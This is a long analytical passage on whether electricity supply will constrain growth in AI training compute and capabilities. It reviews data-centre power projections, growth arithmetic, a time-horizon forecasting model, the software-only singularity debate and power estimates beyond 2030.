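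The 2026 safety report is more optimistic about supply. It concludes that companies' efforts to find power are probably sufficient for runs of about 10 GW, and that energy will probably not stop compute from growing this decade. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* predicted that a 9 GW system would face severe problems with permits and equipment, but noted that companies might spread a run over several sites. A 10 GW run is in the middle of the projected range, so even the more optimistic report does not show that there would be enough power for the largest projected runs.

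### What recent data have overtaken

The projections from 2024 and 2025 now look too low for the next few years. In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reported no known data-centre campus above 1 GW. If the record had doubled every year from Colossus's 280 MW, it would have reached about 940 MW by late November 2026. Colossus 2 had 1,246 MW by then, excluding cooling. EPRI forecast 1–2 GW for 2028, but two sites of that size were already running in 2026. However, Epoch AI notes that a company doesn't necessarily devote a whole data centre to one training run, so a gigawatt site doesn't prove that anyone has done a gigawatt run.

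Total capacity has grown even faster relative to the forecasts. EPRI assumed that AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of 10 GW in 2025 and would pass 100 GW by 2030. Epoch AI later estimated that capacity had reached 30 GW by the end of 2025. Part of the difference arises because EPRI and Epoch AI count overheads and older chips differently, but if 30 GW is right, growth at EPRI's rate of 64 per cent a year would bring the total to 100 GW by the middle of 2028.

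Nobody can extend these trends to 2030 with much confidence. The power of the largest site would reach about 37 GW by the end of 2030 if it kept doubling every ten months, but about 6 GW if it doubled every 21 months, as the sites now under construction imply. All of the difference would have to come from sites where construction has not started.

Surveys of experts give a lower figure for AI as a whole. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute questions every month. The median expert thought that AI would use about 7 per cent of American electricity by 2030 (the 2026 safety report gives the figure as 7.4 per cent). The United States generated 477 GW on average in 2023, so 7.4 per cent is a continuous draw of 35 GW. Data centres running at 70 per cent of capacity would need 50 GW of capacity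 to draw that much. EPRI projects about the same capacity for the country in 2030, but Anthropic expects the industry to need at least 50 GW in 2028.

The experts' median implies that growth will slow considerably. If half of the world's 30 GW was in the United States and ran at 70 per cent, AI used about 2.2 per cent of American electricity at the end of 2025. To reach the median of 7.4 per cent in five years, its use would have to grow by only 27 per cent a year, whereas the IEA found that use by AI-focused data centres rose 50 per cent in 2025. Other forecasters have been raising their projections. EPRI now expects all American data centres to use 9 to 17 per cent of the country's generation in 2030, about 60 per cent more than it anticipated two years earlier (Marshall, 2026, *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*).

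### Sudden losses and slower growth

If compute grows by a factor g each year, it takes

ln F ÷ ln g

years to grow by a factor F. This formula gives very different delays for a blackout and for a slow supply of power.

If compute is growing fivefold a year and half of it is suddenly lost, returning to the previous level takes ln 2 ÷ ln 5 = 0.43 years, or about five months. The industry stays five months behind where it would have been for as long as compute keeps growing at that rate. A loss of 10 per cent delays it by 24 days.

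Even these figures are too high if chip factories keep working, because new chips arrive on schedule even if old ones were lost. If an industry expected to grow from 1 unit of compute to 5 within a year but lost half a unit at the start, it would still have 4.5 at the end, which puts it 24 days behind. Ordinary blackouts also leave the chips intact. If every AI data centre in the world lost power for a week, AI companies would lose that week plus the time needed to restart.

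A fall in the growth rate of compute is much more serious. If compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes ln 100 ÷ ln 5 = 2.9 years. If it only doubles each year, the same increase takes 6.6 years, a delay of 3.8 years. For a thousandfold increase, the delay is 5.7 years. The delay is longer for goals that require more compute because the gap between the two growth paths widens every year.

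Delays in getting power reduce the growth rate of compute only if they keep getting longer. If every site opened one year later than planned, compute would be one year behind schedule but then grow as fast as before. If the delay grew by three months for each year of planned construction, four years of construction would take five, and growth would fall from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year. The queues described earlier are long, but their length in any one year doesn't show whether they are still growing.

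The sites under construction provide a more realistic example than fivefold and twofold growth. If power at the largest site doubled every 21 months and compute per watt still rose 1.4-fold a year, compute there would grow 2.1-fold a year. The table shows how many years a hundredfold increase would take. The figures for effective compute assume that algorithms now improve threefold a year and will either continue at that rate regardless of compute growth or slow in proportion to it.

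| Power at the largest site | Growth in compute per year | Compute | Effective compute, algorithms unaffected | Effective compute, algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 10 months | 3.3× | 3.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| Doubles every 21 months | 2.1× | 6.1 years | 2.5 years | 3.2 years |
| Stops growing | 1.4× | 12.9 years | 3.2 years | 6.7 years |

Under these assumptions, the slowdown in power growth implied by current construction would delay a hundredfold increase in effective compute by six to 14 months. Progress would continue even if power stopped growing completely, but the same increase would take one to five years longer.

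### Growing by taking a larger share

A leading AI company could also keep expanding its compute for some time while the world's total grew slowly, by taking a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. The rest goes to smaller developers, systems that recommend videos and advertisements, and many other uses. If two companies had 20 per cent between them and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40 per cent after about two and a half years and 80 per cent within five.

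If power became scarce, frontier AI companies might outbid everyone else for years before their own growth slowed. Epoch AI expects them to reach a limit eventually. Once they had most of the world's compute, increasing it fourfold a year would require investment in AI data centres to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be possible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. If Epoch AI is right, money could become the limit before electricity does.

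A government could concentrate compute more quickly than companies. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* concludes that an American project that pooled the country's AI chips could reach, by the end of 2027, a scale of training that companies would otherwise reach around 2030. The project would cost a smaller share of GDP each year than NASA did during the Apollo programme, and a shortage of chips would limit it before a shortage of electricity did.

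A company can also move compute from its customers to its researchers. In 2025, Epoch AI described AI's power use as split about equally between training, experiments and inference. With that split, a company that stopped serving users could raise its research compute by half, equal to about four months of growth at 3.3-fold a year. It could do this only once, and it would lose the revenue that pays for the chips.

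### A forecast of AI capabilities under slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect AI systems' time horizons, a measure of their capability. METR, a research organisation, tests AI systems on software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while compute also grew at a steady rate.

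The model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon Y depend on training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C).

The second describes how algorithms improve, using compute for experiments E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If experiments stayed the same size, progress would gradually slow. If E keeps growing at a steady rate, A settles into growing λ/β times as fast as E. Combining the two equations gives

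growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E),

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens for each extra 1 per cent of training compute. If a company increases training and experiments in step, the growth of the horizon is proportional to the growth of total research compute. When one halves, so does the other.

This works only if ε stays constant as models get larger. To check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within each group of results, or 95 per cent after a correction for models whose training data was not in proportion to their size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training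 compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. They don't regard this as decisive, because they tested only two families and saw signs that the line flattens at high levels of compute.

For future compute they used OpenAI's own spending forecast, as reported by the news site The Information. It keeps to the past trend until about 2028 and then slows. The delays are substantial:

- AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.
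- AI that completes one-month tasks 80 per cent of the time arrives seven years later than on trend.
- AI that completes one-week tasks half the time arrives about two years late, or seven years late if the returns to compute diminish as the flattening suggests.

Harder milestones slip further because AI has to cover more of the distance after growth has slowed.

The slowdown in this forecast comes from OpenAI's budget, not from a shortage of electricity. But the model requires only a growth rate for compute, so it can also be used to estimate the effect of a power shortage. If compute grew 2.1-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, the horizon would double every 11 months instead of every seven.

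Later data fit the proportional rule badly. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and other estimates published in 2026 are about four months. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, so faster growth in its compute can't explain the speedup. Something else must have caused it, perhaps new training methods, and could also partly offset a shortage of power. The spending forecast has held up better so far, but it did not predict a slowdown until 2028. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's amount, and the company expects to have more than 10 GW in 2027.

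### Whether AI research could continue on fixed compute

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments, rather than researchers, limit the search for better algorithms. This assumption, which they call contestable, rules out what some researchers call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems do the research themselves. Each improvement in algorithms lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which find the next improvement sooner. AI progress could then keep accelerating without any increase in data centres' electricity supply.

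An appendix to the paper contains a version of the model that one can use to test this idea. It adds research labour L:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ,

where α is the weight of labour relative to experiments. Suppose that E is fixed, and that AI labour grows in proportion to A because better algorithms let the same chips do more work. The growth rate of A then varies as A^(αλ−β). Progress accelerates if α × (λ/β) is greater than 1, and gradually slows if it is less.

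The paper quotes estimates for OpenAI of about 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β. Their product is 0.64, so research on fixed compute would continue but slow down. The product could easily pass 1, for example if better algorithms also made each AI researcher more capable, so that doubling A roughly tripled the effective labour. The estimates also describe one company with human staff, and may not hold for a laboratory staffed by AI researchers.

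Those who doubt the software-only scenario reply that a million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would have more ideas than they could test, and that some methods work in small models but fail in large ones. The equation may understate this problem, because it lets extra labour make up for any shortage of experiments. AI companies' use of compute suggests that experiments matter a great deal. Whitfill and colleagues cite an Epoch AI analysis which found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and in one version of their model they assume that final training takes only a tenth of research compute.

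This disagreement matters more if the power shortage is severe. In the table above, the two sides differ by about eight months if power at the largest site doubles every 21 months, and by three and a half years if power stops growing. Epoch AI takes a position between the two. It calls the growth of compute the key physical trend behind AI progress, but it expects no "wall" if that growth slows, because chips will still improve and companies can still do research and train new models with the compute they have.

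### Gigantic clusters and the limits beyond 2030

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded an investment firm, predicted in his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* that AI would be better than people at nearly every task by 2027. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) reported that he expected the most advanced models to run on 10 GW by 2028, at a cost of several hundred billion dollars, and on 100 GW by 2030, at a cost of a trillion dollars. He considered even the 100 GW cluster "surprisingly doable" with natural gas from about 1,200 new wells.

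Nautilus objected that Aschenbrenner had underestimated two limits, energy and data. A 100 GW cluster needs the output of about 100 typical power plants. Building it would also mean producing more of every component, moving materials and getting plans approved, which are all slow and depend on people. The article concluded that no one could build such a cluster and the robot workforce he also predicted within six years.

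Nautilus looks right so far about the largest clusters. The biggest site that Epoch AI tracks should reach about 2.3 GW in the spring of 2028, less than a quarter of Aschenbrenner's figure for that year. OpenAI might have 10 GW by then, but that capacity would be spread over many sites and shared with its customers. To reach 100 GW by the end of 2030, the largest site would have to grow nearly threefold a year, compared with 2.3-fold recently. It would then need about as much power as EPRI expected all the world's AI data centres to have.

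Yet energy has held AI back less than the Nautilus article suggests. The article presented the need for ten new power plants by 2028 as daunting, but the world's AI data centres appear to have added more capacity than that in 2025 alone. The writer also agreed that AI would soon outsmart people and never claimed that energy would prevent this. The disagreement was only about how fast science, industry and society would change afterwards.

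Training compute can't keep growing at its present rate for long after 2030. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) extends the trend to 2035 at 3.5-fold a year, an increase of about 80,000-fold in nine years, and divides that increase between energy and efficiency. If efficiency rose 1.4-fold a year, it would improve 21-fold over the period, and energy use would have to grow 3,900-fold. A training run that drew 150 megawatts in 2026 would need nearly 590 GW in 2035 if it took the same time, more than the United States now generates. EPRI similarly concludes that growth of fourfold a year must slow, almost certainly by the 2030s, unless AI transforms the economy first.

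Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, project AI's electricity use to 2050. They added an AI sector to the Global Change Analysis Model, a large simulation of energy, land use and the economy. They calculate AI's electricity use by multiplying the amount of computation the economy demands by the energy each unit of computation takes. Demand for computation depends on its price and on people's incomes.

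If efficiency stayed fixed, American AI would use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly a tenth of the country's electricity. Different assumptions about how strongly customers respond to price change the result by no more than 5 per cent either way, but assumptions about their response to income matter much more. In the central case, demand for AI rises 2.5 per cent when incomes rise 1 per cent. If it rises 3.5 per cent instead, electricity use in mid-century is about 150 per cent higher. When Kim and colleagues let efficiency double every 2.3 years until 2035, electricity use fell so low that they considered the result implausible.

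The model describes a mature industry, whose electricity use doubles between 2030 and 2050 with no change in efficiency, so the amount of computation grows by only about 3.5 per cent a year. The world's AI computing capacity has recently been growing 3.3-fold a year, according to the Stanford report described in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026). If growth in demand does slow after 2030, electricity will be easy to supply by the standards of the 2020s, but the model can't show that it will slow. The model also leaves out local limits on the grid, which have caused most of the delays so far.

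### How forecasts of AI timelines treat power

Some AI forecasts do consider energy, contrary to what the newcomer who started the LessWrong discussion in the second section thought. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* examines whether compute can keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, and considers power before chips and data. Relying on Epoch AI's 2024 study, it concludes that this growth is technically feasible, but notes that developers may not be willing to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

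In forecasts like these, power matters only through its effect on compute. Whitfill and colleagues have put their model online, so anyone who expects the grid to hold back AI can enter a slow path for compute and see the resulting time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel how much electricity AI will use, not how much it will be able to get, and so treats electricity as a result of AI's growth. None of the projections in this section allows for a worldwide decline in net energy. EPRI's and Epoch AI's cover the next few years, when even pessimists expect total energy to fall slowly, if at all.

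Forecasters who simply extend past trends in capability assume that delays in supplying power won't get worse. Capabilities improved at their recent rate while power at the largest site grew 2.3-fold a year, despite grid-connection queues and late transformers. A straight extrapolation to 2030 therefore needs no correction for the delays that already exist.
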